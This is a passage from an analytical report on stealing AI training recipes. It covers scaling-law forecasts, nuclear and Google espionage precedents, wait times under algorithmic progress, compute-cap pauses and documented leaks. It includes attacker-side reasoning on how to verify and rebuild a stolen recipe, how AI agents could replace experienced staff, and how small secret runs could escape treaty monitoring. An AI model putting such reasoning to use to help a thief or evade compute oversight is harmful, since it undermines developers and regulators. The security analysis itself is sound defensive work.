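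Forecasts of ordinary abilities aren't very dependable either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data and found that task performance closely followed a linear scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs* (2025) reports that extra compute improves a model more in some subjects than in others, so average loss is a poor measure of performance in any one subject.

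Other researchers have had better results. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) cut the average error across 66 tasks from 3.56% to 1.99% by training a neural network to make the forecasts. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski and colleagues, 2026) predicted test accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those in its experiments. That would help a thief who could run a fairly large trial, but in the example above, the final run is 1,000 times larger than the biggest trial.

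OpenAI's predictions about GPT-4 had a similar limit. The company used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute to predict how often GPT-4 would solve certain programming problems, and most of the predictions were accurate. But OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems, and its method worked only for problems that the smaller models could solve at least occasionally. A new dangerous ability would probably be more like the omitted problems. The GPT-4 Technical Report also describes a test on which performance had got worse as models grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

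### What a thief learns from the decision to stop

A thief may learn more from the developer's reasons for stopping than from its scaling curves. OpenAI said in the GPT-4 report that it planned to record forecasts of various abilities before training large models. If a developer stops because of such a forecast, a thief who steals it learns what the people closest to the project expected the model to do and how confident they were. The thief also learns that this recipe may be worth more than the developer's others.

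But a decision to stop doesn't mean the ability was likely. A careful developer might stop over a 10% chance of a catastrophic ability, because the harm would be so great. A thief who wants that ability would then face a 90% chance that a $0.7 billion run fails to produce it. The developer could also have stopped because its safeguards weren't ready or a government objected, and those reasons are weaker evidence of what the recipe would produce.

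An attacker who reads the stolen files may still not learn whether the recipe works at full scale, because the developer's own staff don't know. OpenAI could settle its worries about Astra by testing it, but a developer that stops before training has no model to test.

### Attackers who can afford only one run

A run can fail in two ways. The recipe may be unable to produce the ability at all, or it may be sound but the run goes wrong because of a bad setting or an instability. More attempts help only with the latter. If *q* is the chance that the recipe can produce the ability and *p* is the chance that any one run succeeds with a sound recipe, then:

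chance of success in *n* runs = *q* × (1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>)

Suppose both *q* and *p* are 0.6. An attacker who can afford one run has a 36% chance of getting the dangerous model. With two runs the chance is 50%, and with three it is 56%, but no number of runs can raise it above 60%. In practice, an attacker with several runs would do somewhat better, because a team can learn from its mistakes, which should raise *p*.

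After one failure, the chance that the recipe was never going to work rises from 40% to about 63%. A rich attacker can investigate and decide whether to try again, but one who has spent everything can't use what they learned.

A trial at a tenth of full size would help both attackers. In the example, it would take about two weeks on 100,000 chips, and the attacker would then have to extrapolate only tenfold. An attacker with just enough money for one full run could pay for the trial by making the final run 10% smaller, which raises the forecast loss only from 1.868 to 1.871. But if the trial goes badly, the richer attacker can change the recipe and test it again, while the poorer one must either use an untested fix or keep shrinking the final run to pay for more trials.

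Arcee AI, an American start-up, was in a similar position when it trained its Trinity Large model. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* puts the cost at about $20 million, for 33 days on 2,048 chips. In early runs, some of the model's experts stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. Short of time, the team introduced six fixes at once, including a new way of balancing the experts. The final run was stable, but the team can't tell which of the fixes it needed.

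A thief who could afford only one training run would be taking a bigger gamble than Arcee, because they would be using another team's recipe to try to produce an ability that may never appear. They might do better to steal the finished weights of a weaker model, which they could test before spending much on it.

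## Can written notes replace the people who wrote them?

A thief who steals a recipe can't ask the developer's staff what to do when something goes wrong, and can get their tacit knowledge only by hiring them away. If much of the difficulty of training a large model comes from needing that knowledge, the files are less useful than they seem. Past thefts of nuclear designs, and a recent theft of documents about Google's AI infrastructure, give some idea of how much a thief can do with documents alone.

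### What the files record

Some knowledge stays unwritten because everyone on a team already has it. Engineers who have worked together for years don't write down which warning messages they can safely ignore. Other skills are hard to put into words. A researcher who has watched dozens of training runs may be able to tell that a sudden jump in the loss will pass, but not be able to give a rule for it. Sometimes the staff don't know why their own method works. Arcee's engineers introduced six fixes at once and still can't tell which ones they needed, so even perfect notes from that team would lack this information.

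AI training should rely less on unwritten knowledge than most technologies do, because it is a computation. Building a delicate machine depends partly on how someone handles the tools and materials, which a written description can easily leave out. A training program has to specify every step for the computer to carry it out. If the learning rate falls on a certain schedule, the schedule is in the code, even if nobody remembers why the team chose it. The logs show what happened at each step, and the code's history shows what the team changed and when. Someone with these files is much better off than the DAPO team was when it tried to match DeepSeek's R1 with only a published paper.

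The thief can also check cheaply whether they have understood the recipe. Suppose the developer forecast a $0.7 billion run from three trial runs. The smallest trial used a hundred-thousandth of the full run's compute, so repeating it costs about $7,000. Repeating the other two costs about $70,000 and $700,000. If the thief's copies reach the same losses that the developer logged, the thief has probably got the data, code and settings right. If they don't, the thief learns for under $1 million that something is missing.

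These checks cover only what matters in small runs, though, and software that works on 1,000 chips may fail on 100,000. The recipe also lacks the post-training settings for the planned model, and finding them takes judgement about which experiments to run and how to read the results.

A developer that has finished training a model has logs of the whole run, including the crashes and how the staff responded. Those logs would be a good substitute for some of the staff's experience. A developer that stops before training has no such logs for the planned model. Its staff haven't trained that model either, but they may have trained other large models, which the thief's engineers may not have done.

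The cost of some of this inexperience can be roughly estimated. At $2 per chip-hour, 100,000 chips cost $200,000 an hour. If the thief's team stops the run for three days to find a fault that the developer's staff would have recognised at once, the delay costs about $14 million, or 2% of the run. A rich attacker can afford several such delays. A wrong diagnosis costs far more if it lets a faulty run continue to the end.

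Skill also accounts for much of the uncertainty in the estimated cost of rebuilding one model, which ranges from $0.65 billion to $1.75 billion. Two teams could steal the same files and end up at opposite ends of that range because one could use them much better.

### Two nuclear programmes that used stolen designs

In June 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that the United States tested a month later. The Soviet Union exploded a close copy in August 1949, about four years after receiving the description. The Americans had taken about three years to build the original, counting from the start of their full-scale programme in 1942.

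Producing plutonium, rather than designing the bomb, held the Soviet programme back. It required finding uranium, building a reactor, and extracting the plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel. The Soviet Union had very little uranium at first. It started a small experimental reactor in December 1946 and its first production reactor in June 1948, about 14 months before its first bomb test.

Compute is AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. An attacker can't copy it from a server, and even a perfect recipe is useless without it. But companies sell and rent chips, whereas nobody would sell plutonium to the Soviet Union. An attacker with money might therefore overcome this obstacle much faster than the Soviet Union did, especially if it already owns a large cluster.

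The Soviet physicists also knew that the design worked, because the Americans had tested it and then used it on Nagasaki. They had ideas for a better bomb, which they tested in 1951, but the leadership wanted to copy the proven one first. Someone who steals a recipe from a developer that stopped before training has no such proof that the recipe works.

We can learn little from the Soviet case about attackers with weak teams. The Soviet physicists who received the stolen information were good enough to design a bomb themselves, and they checked much of the information with their own calculations and experiments. A leading AI company that stole a competitor's recipe would be in a similar position.

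Pakistan's programme relied more heavily on one person who had worked near the original technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands from 1972 for a contractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. These spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall and the lighter ones, which a bomb needs, can be drawn off. Khan returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with centrifuge designs and information about parts suppliers.

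Pakistan bought many of the parts and much of the equipment from foreign companies. It enriched a small amount of uranium in 1978 and could produce enough for weapons by the mid-1980s, roughly a decade after the theft. It first tested a bomb in 1998.

The list of suppliers was valuable because Pakistan could use it to find things it couldn't make. Someone who steals an AI recipe needs such a list less, since much of the software and many base models are free to download. Copying is also easier in AI, because a copied program is identical to the original. A team with accurate centrifuge drawings still has to learn to make the parts precisely enough, because a centrifuge spins so fast that a small flaw in the metal or a slight imbalance can destroy it.

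In one respect, though, a centrifuge plant is easier to start than a final training run. Its builders can begin with a few machines, learn from the ones that break, and add more. The training run needs thousands of chips working in step from the beginning, and a fault in one can stop the rest.

Both countries spent much of their time getting materials and equipment, so neither case shows how long a lack of skill alone would delay a thief.

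### The theft of Google's AI infrastructure documents

The closest precedent in AI is the case of Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019 and helped develop its supercomputing data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential AI Technology* (2026), he copied more than 2,000 pages containing AI trade secrets to a personal account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The government says he took 1,255 documents in all, with an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case*.

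The stolen trade secrets described the AI chips Google designs, called Tensor Processing Units, and its systems built from graphics processors. They also covered the software that lets the chips communicate, the software that combines thousands of them into one supercomputer, and a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines.

These documents would mainly have helped someone build a large AI cluster and run it well. Their main overlap with a training recipe is the software for using many chips at once. The case is therefore a better guide to stealing infrastructure know-how than to stealing the plans for a particular model.

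In June 2022, while still at Google, Ding was discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, and by early 2023 he was founding his own in China, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* (2026) quotes a company document from November 2023 that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". In December, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer. A grand jury indicted him in March 2024.

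At the trial in January 2026, the two sides disagreed about how valuable the documents were. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026) reports that the jury had to consider 105 documents in seven categories. Prosecution experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google more than ten years to build. One prosecutor told the jury that Ding wanted more than he could get with his own knowledge and experience.

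Ding's lawyer said of the documents that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". He also argued that they weren't trade secrets, partly because more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and some of the information was already in patents. The jury convicted Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage.

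In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, acquitted Ding of the espionage charges but upheld the rest of the verdict. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer's espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (2026) explains that economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires a connection to a foreign state. Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, while he was copying the files, that he would benefit the Chinese government. In a passage quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, after the copying that the charges covered.

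The ruling called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Atkins, 2026, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). But at the sentencing on 1 September, Chhabria called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defence had asked for three months of home confinement, which he thought too lenient for such a serious offence.

Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. He must also pay about $189,000 for Google's losses and a fine, which Miller reports as $2,500 and Mint as $25,000.

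The Justice Department is appealing against the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* (2026).

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The department said MiraclePlus had bought a stake in Zhisuan. MiraclePlus denies investing, and China's commerce ministry says the country's progress in AI has nothing to do with stolen trade secrets.

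### Did anyone build anything from Google's files?

There is no public evidence that Ding or his company, Zhisuan, built a supercomputer from the documents. The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026) reports that Zhisuan developed a software platform to help train AI models, but it isn't known whether the platform used anything from Google. The State Department says more generally that Zhisuan took part in the theft or benefited from it. Ding's lawyers told the court before his sentencing that Zhisuan was defunct.

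This does not prove that documents are of little use without the team that wrote them. Ding left Google less than a year after founding the company, and prosecutors charged him about three months later. A company that young would probably not have built a large AI supercomputer in that time even if its staff had all the necessary skill. It would also have needed chips, data-centre space and a lot of money.

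The amount of material would also have slowed him down. At two minutes a page, reading 14,000 pages takes about 467 hours, or nearly 12 weeks of full-time work. A team would then have had to decide which parts still applied, since Google had designed much of the system around chips it makes for itself.

The documents may have been useful to Ding even if he built nothing. Prosecutors said he copied more of them when investors asked for technical details. If so, the files helped him sound able to build the machine. He could also offer investors his experience at Google, so his company had some tacit knowledge as well as the notes.

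This case is still not a good test of whether notes can replace people. A better test would be a well-funded team that had all of a developer's files and enough chips but had never employed anyone from that developer. If a company or government has tried this, it has had strong reasons to keep it secret.

### AI agents as a substitute for experienced engineers

A thief without such engineers might use AI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. An agent could read thousands of pages of notes far faster than a person, work out how the parts of the code fit together, and change the code to run on different chips. It could then repeat the developer's trial runs and compare the losses with those in the stolen logs. This work suits agents well because they can use the logs to check whether each attempt succeeded.

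*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026) gives some early evidence. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

This is less reassuring for developers than it may sound. Kirgis and colleagues tested whether agents could do open-ended research, which also requires judgement about what to try and what the results mean. A thief with a good recipe needs less of that judgement, because the developer has already chosen the methods. The thief mostly needs engineering, which the agents managed without help. Two case studies are very little evidence, though, and getting the code for a research paper to work is much easier than keeping 100,000 chips running for months.

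Agents would probably help least where the recipe is incomplete. Suppose the loss in the thief's final run rises above the forecast after two months. An agent can search the logs and propose ten explanations, but testing them all at full size would be too expensive, so someone still has to judge which to test and whether to stop the run. Similarly, agents could try many post-training settings on small models, but the thief would still have to decide which results to trust for the large new base model.

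When developers use agents for their own research, less of their knowledge may stay tacit, too. Two engineers who solve a problem over lunch may never write down how they did it, whereas an agent given the same problem can leave a log of its instructions, its failed attempts and the final fix. The log won't contain everything the engineers know, but a thief who steals it could learn things that people used to keep in their heads.

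## How long does the absence of weights hold an attacker back?

An attacker who can't afford a training run today may be able to afford it in a year or two. Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less compute, and chips keep getting cheaper. A developer that stops before training therefore only delays attackers. The length of the delay depends on how fast the cost falls and on whether other developers also stop.

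### Turning a rate of progress into a waiting time

Suppose the compute needed for a given model falls by a factor of *g* each year, and the cost of the run today is *k* times what an attacker can afford. The attacker has to wait:

years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

An attacker with $70 million could pay for a tenth of the $0.7 billion run in the earlier example. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, the attacker could afford the whole run after ln 10 ÷ ln 3, or about 2.1, years. The wait is 1.3 years if the compute falls sixfold a year, 0.8 years at 16-fold and 0.6 years at 60-fold. The attacker then still has to prepare and carry out the run.

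All four rates are published estimates of recent progress. They differ so much mainly because they measure different things.

### Why the estimates range from 3 to 60

The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). They collected results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on how well they predicted the same standard collections of text. They fitted a scaling law in which a model's size and training data count for more the later the model appeared. Under that law, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The attacker with a tenth of the money would wait 17 months at the low end of that interval and nearly four years at the high end. The estimate covers only pretraining and assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one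 time, which could make it much too high or too low.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that:

capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

In this formula, *k* is how much a model gains from extra compute when the methods stay the same, and *b* is the quality of the methods. The estimate of *k*, 0.168, comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e<sup>0.297 ÷ 0.168</sup>, or about 6. The estimate of *k* is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

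The two highest rates come from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), he used a simpler method. For each of several scores on an index of ten benchmarks, he found the models that reached the score with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average that gave more weight to the lines he trusted most. The individual lines ranged from twofold to 30,000-fold. His overall estimate was 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

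A reader objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, had set the starting points too high. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average dropped to 44. The reader conceded the point and agreed that threefold was too low, but still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers tune newer models to do well on benchmarks.

Scher measured catch-up, or how soon someone can repeat with less compute what another developer has already done. Those who follow know that the goal is possible and can often train on the leading model's answers. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an informal newsletter from 2026, gives an early example. DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

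An attacker has nothing to imitate until someone trains the planned model or one equal to it, so the lower rates are probably a better guide to the wait. The higher rates become more relevant if a rival trains an equivalent. Epoch AI's best guess for overall progress is tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold.

All these rates may be too high for attackers who can afford only small runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that at 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, all the algorithmic progress they studied might reduce the compute needed by only a factor of 20, less than hardware improved over the same time. Progress was also uneven. At the scale of 2023 models, the switch to transformers alone accounted for 72% of the gains, measured logarithmically. An attacker could therefore gain little from years of waiting, then become able to afford the run soon after a single discovery.

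### Cheaper chips

The money needed falls faster than the compute needed, because a dollar buys more computing each year. Epoch AI assumes that a dollar spent on chips buys 1.35 times as much computing each year, so if the compute needed falls threefold in a year, the cost falls roughly fourfold. The table gives the wait in years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Attacker with a tenth of the money | The same, with cheaper chips | Attacker with a hundredth, with cheaper chips |
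|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 10-fold | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 16-fold | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| 60-fold | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

MiniMax's yearly R&D compute budget is about a fifth of the cost of this run. A company with that much to spend on the run would have to wait about 14 months before it could afford it at the slowest rate in the table, or about 7 months at the tenfold rate. Export controls could lengthen the wait by raising the price the company pays for chips, while a growing budget would shorten it.

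### A stolen recipe is a single step

An estimate of the attacker's delay can easily include a stolen recipe twice, because general rates of progress already include methods that spread between developers through papers, new hires or leaks. A theft causes a single drop in the compute the attacker needs, on the day of the theft. After that, the attacker's compute needs fall no faster than anyone else's, unless a spy keeps copying new work.

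Suppose the recipe is three times as efficient as the best public methods, so the $0.7 billion run would cost $2.1 billion without it. If progress cuts the cost to a third each year, an attacker with $70 million would have to wait 3.1 years to afford the run using public methods. With the recipe, the wait could be as short as 2.1 years. Someone who wrongly assumed that the theft tripled the rate of progress, from threefold to ninefold a year, would estimate a wait of about one year.

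Even the 2.1 years assumes that every later public improvement works on top of the recipe. Some of these improvements will be methods the recipe already contains, and those give the thief nothing new. If public research spent the next year rediscovering the recipe and nothing else, a thief who was still saving up for the run would have gained no time at all. For a recipe with an efficiency multiplier of *m*:

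most time saved = ln *m* ÷ ln *g* years

Only an attacker who can pay for the training run straight away is sure to save all of this time, so theft speeds up rich attackers more than poor ones.

### How soon a recipe goes out of date

The same formula roughly estimates how long the recipe stays better than public methods. With a multiplier of 3, that is a year if public methods improve threefold per year, about 7 months at sixfold and less than 5 months at 16-fold. These are averages, and a particular secret could last much longer if nobody else looks for it.

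The gap between open-weight and closed models gives a rough check on these numbers. Epoch AI compared the best open model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 with the earlier leaders on its capabilities index. The open models trailed by an average of four months. This counts an open model as caught up if it might plausibly be as good as the earlier leader. Requiring a higher score raises the lag to six months.

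The true gap may well be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and the leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, so a measured gap of four months would really be nearly eight. In cybersecurity, the best open model in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months behind the closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. That model, GLM-5.3, turned Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users into working exploits for about $1,000 each.

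The lag reflects differences in compute and data as well as secret methods, so it doesn't directly measure how long a recipe stays useful. But it suggests that a typical lead lasts months rather than years. Once an open model has the dangerous ability, a thief who wanted only that ability no longer needs the recipe.

### If one developer stops and its rivals carry on

When a single company stops, its rivals will probably build something equivalent before long. Theft can't bring the model forward by more than the company's lead, and the thief also needs time to rebuild it:

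most time gained by theft = lead − time to rebuild

The lead may be short. Ho and colleagues found that the ten most capable models in late 2025, which came from several companies, were within about 0.2 points of one another on their scale, while the frontier was rising by 0.55 points a year. That puts the models within about four months of each other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months even if the whole United States stopped.

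A well-equipped thief would need eight or nine months to rebuild a model that requires a full pretraining run. If the developer is six months ahead of its rivals, one of them would build such a model before the thief did, so the theft wouldn't make it available any sooner. With a two-year lead, the theft could make it available about 15 months sooner. Theft is also more dangerous if the ability comes from a few weeks of post-training on a model the thief already has, because it could then eliminate most of the developer's lead, even if that lead is only six months.

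Theft can also change who has the model first, since a government that would have come third might get it before the nearest competitor. Poorer attackers would usually do better to wait for an open-weight equivalent. If a rival matched the planned model after six months and an open model followed six months later, the wait would be a year. At threefold progress, an attacker with a tenth of the money would have to wait 1.6 years before starting the run, and would be relying on an untested recipe. This comparison changes if the open developers also decide the ability is too dangerous to release.

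### If everyone stops under a compute limit

If all developers stop, no rival is about to build the model anyway, so a thief's gain is not limited by how far the developer was ahead of its rivals. A leaked recipe could then be the reason the model is built.

A worldwide limit on training compute is the usual proposal for such a pause. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of one. A more detailed proposal by Scher and colleagues, all at MIRI, would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility. At a fairly optimistic speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP and about two years to reach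 10<sup>24</sup>.

The proposal calls for the world to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control who runs it as well as who trains new ones, which would be far more intrusive.

The planned model in the earlier example needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is 500 times the limit. If research continued and cut the compute needed to a third each year, a thief with the recipe could train the model within the limit after about 5.7 years. Without the recipe, it would take up to 6.7 years. For a model this large, progress by other researchers does much more than the leak to bring training within the limit.

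A leak matters more for a model just over the ban's compute limit. Suppose a dangerous model needs 2.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP with public methods and 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> with a stolen recipe. The theft alone brings it under the limit. A secret project would also need fewer chips, making it harder to find. A capable model could plausibly need this little compute, since DeepSeek-R1 took only about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in total.

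### Should such a pause restrict research too?

MIRI's draft would restrict research on better AI algorithms because compute limits would otherwise become less effective each year. Scher and colleagues think a cluster of 100,000 H100s is easy to find and one of 10,000 probably is too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think finding fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 10,000 after 2.1 years, 1,000 after 4.2 and 100 after 6.3. At the 20-fold rate that Scher proposed a month after the draft appeared, it would need 100 chips after 2.3 years. A leaked recipe with a multiplier of 3 would bring each date forward by up to a year at the slower rate.

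Sudden jumps in efficiency are also a concern because they would give inspectors little warning. The transformer alone cut compute needs by an estimated factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. A new approach to AI that needed far less computing could make limits on computing useless.

Countries would check compliance through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. The paper argues that this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods. However, experiments below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would need no approval, and the small number of skilled people will help less if AI agents can do more of the work.

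Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. They argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give one to ten people unrivalled power. That argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence is likely without an agreement. Scher and colleagues also admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign one, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency measures.

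The compute limit might also slow research, which would weaken the case for restricting research separately. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago review which found that the largest past algorithmic advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and test. If that is still true, threefold progress wouldn't continue if nobody could run large experiments. But Epoch AI thinks that most recent gains have come from better data, some of it written by existing models. The draft would let people keep using those models, so this kind of progress might continue under the limit. A compute limit alone would probably hold for longer than the historical rates imply, but nobody has measured how much longer.

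Restricting research can also keep existing recipes valuable for longer. Normally, a stolen recipe loses its value as others find the same methods or better ones. If the restrictions work, that stops happening, and a recipe stolen five years into the pause could be almost as useful as one stolen on the first day. Developers that already hold a recipe would have to keep it secret for as long as the pause lasted, which Scher and colleagues think could be decades.

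## How do recipes leak, and how well can they be guarded during a pause?

A training recipe is harder to keep secret for years than a weight file, because the recipe is spread across the developer's systems, its contractors' systems and its employees' memories. A pause should make the recipe easier to guard, since few people need it when nobody is about to train the model. How much easier depends on how recipes leak.

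### Why a weight file is easier to contain

A developer can keep model weights on a small number of servers and limit how fast data leaves them. Employees rarely need the weights file, because they can use the model through an interface. If the developer capped traffic to unapproved destinations at 1 megabit a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about three months, compared with 22 hours at 100 megabits a second, so the security team would have much longer to notice.

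A cap like that doesn't protect a data filter that a researcher can describe in one sentence. Researchers also need to know about the filter to do their work, so descriptions of it end up in code, test results, presentations and chat. From the second security level up, RAND's standards keep weights off laptops, which rules out many kinds of attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think it would be extremely difficult, and possibly infeasible, to isolate algorithmic insights as completely as weights.

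Limits on outgoing data are fairly good at protecting the bulky parts of a recipe, such as the cleaned training text and the practice tasks. Someone who overhears a conversation about them learns the idea but still has to build the material.

A developer's own AI tools can spread secrets too. Security staff at frontier companies told RAND they worry about coding assistants with access to most of a company's code. An employee who asks such an assistant an innocent question could get an answer based on another team's restricted work.

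### What worried RAND's experts

RAND based its framework mainly on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. Before the workshop, participants filled in worksheets rating which attacks were feasible for which attackers and how well various defences would work. RAND's researchers compared the two sets of ratings to find where the proposed defences were too weak or needlessly strong. They also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each, and later asked people from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to point out anything the researchers had missed.

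The resulting catalogue has 44 methods of attack in nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing that system altogether
- attacks specific to AI
- human intelligence, which means getting information from or through people
- indirect access to data or networks, including surveillance
- unauthorised physical access
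- supply-chain attacks

RAND had already listed 38 of the 44 in its 2024 study of model weights. The other six are specific to insights, and most of them involve someone watching, listening or asking questions. Overhearing a meeting may be enough to steal an insight, though it is of little use for stealing a terabyte of weights.

The workshop participants consistently ranked human intelligence as the most serious category. This category includes careless employees as well as spies, since a researcher can give something away in a conference talk or a chat with friends. The participants also rated several methods as feasible even for an amateur with a few days and $1,000, because these methods depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill.

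These ratings are opinions about what could happen, and nobody has a count of actual leaks to check them against. The mix of participants may also have affected them. RAND's list of their specialities has three entries for human intelligence and eight for security engineering and leadership, but only one for AI research, so the group was better placed to judge how a spy would work than how much a precaution would slow down a laboratory.

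### Three exposures

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and stole details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its AI, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report carried by The Star and based on two unnamed sources. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* adds that the hacker apparently didn't obtain training data, algorithms, results or customer data.

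The hacker could have learned how an algorithm works without seeing its code, by reading researchers' explanations to each other. The reports don't say which designs the hacker read about or whether anyone used them.

OpenAI told its staff and board about the breach in April 2023. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI’s Internal AI Details Stolen in 2023 Breach, NYT Reports* (2024) says executives decided not to tell the public because the hacker hadn't stolen any information about customers or partners. OpenAI still hadn't disclosed the breach when the story appeared in July 2024, as Fortune (2024) notes. A company that loses only research ideas may see no reason to tell anyone, so the public record probably misses many such leaks.

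The second exposure is through insiders. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers, who had helped train its Grok models. Li had access to components across xAI's whole technology stack, according to PPC Land, and the complaint says he uploaded confidential data to personal storage three days before resigning to join OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025), xAI claims he admitted the theft in writing with a criminal lawyer present. The company also says it later found more stolen material on his devices that he hadn't disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg (2025).

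These are xAI's allegations. The news reports describe the files only in general terms and don't establish that OpenAI received any of them. xAI also sued OpenAI itself, pointing to eight employees who had left for OpenAI around the same time. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that suit in February 2026 and again in June, the second time without letting xAI amend its complaint, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). She ruled that asking a new hire about past work doesn't amount to encouraging theft.

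Trade-secret law therefore seems more useful against people who copy files than against the companies that later employ them. Copying also leaves evidence, as it did when Linwei Ding took documents from Google. But if a former employee passes on an insight from memory in conversation at a new job, the old employer will probably never find out.

The third exposure was at Mercor, a contractor that recruits experts, such as doctors and lawyers, to help produce training data for AI developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. At the end of March 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen as much as four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor confirmed a breach. The company said the breach resulted from an attack on LiteLLM, a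 free software library for connecting applications to AI services, and that the attack had affected thousands of companies. It didn't respond to specific questions about the hackers' claims.

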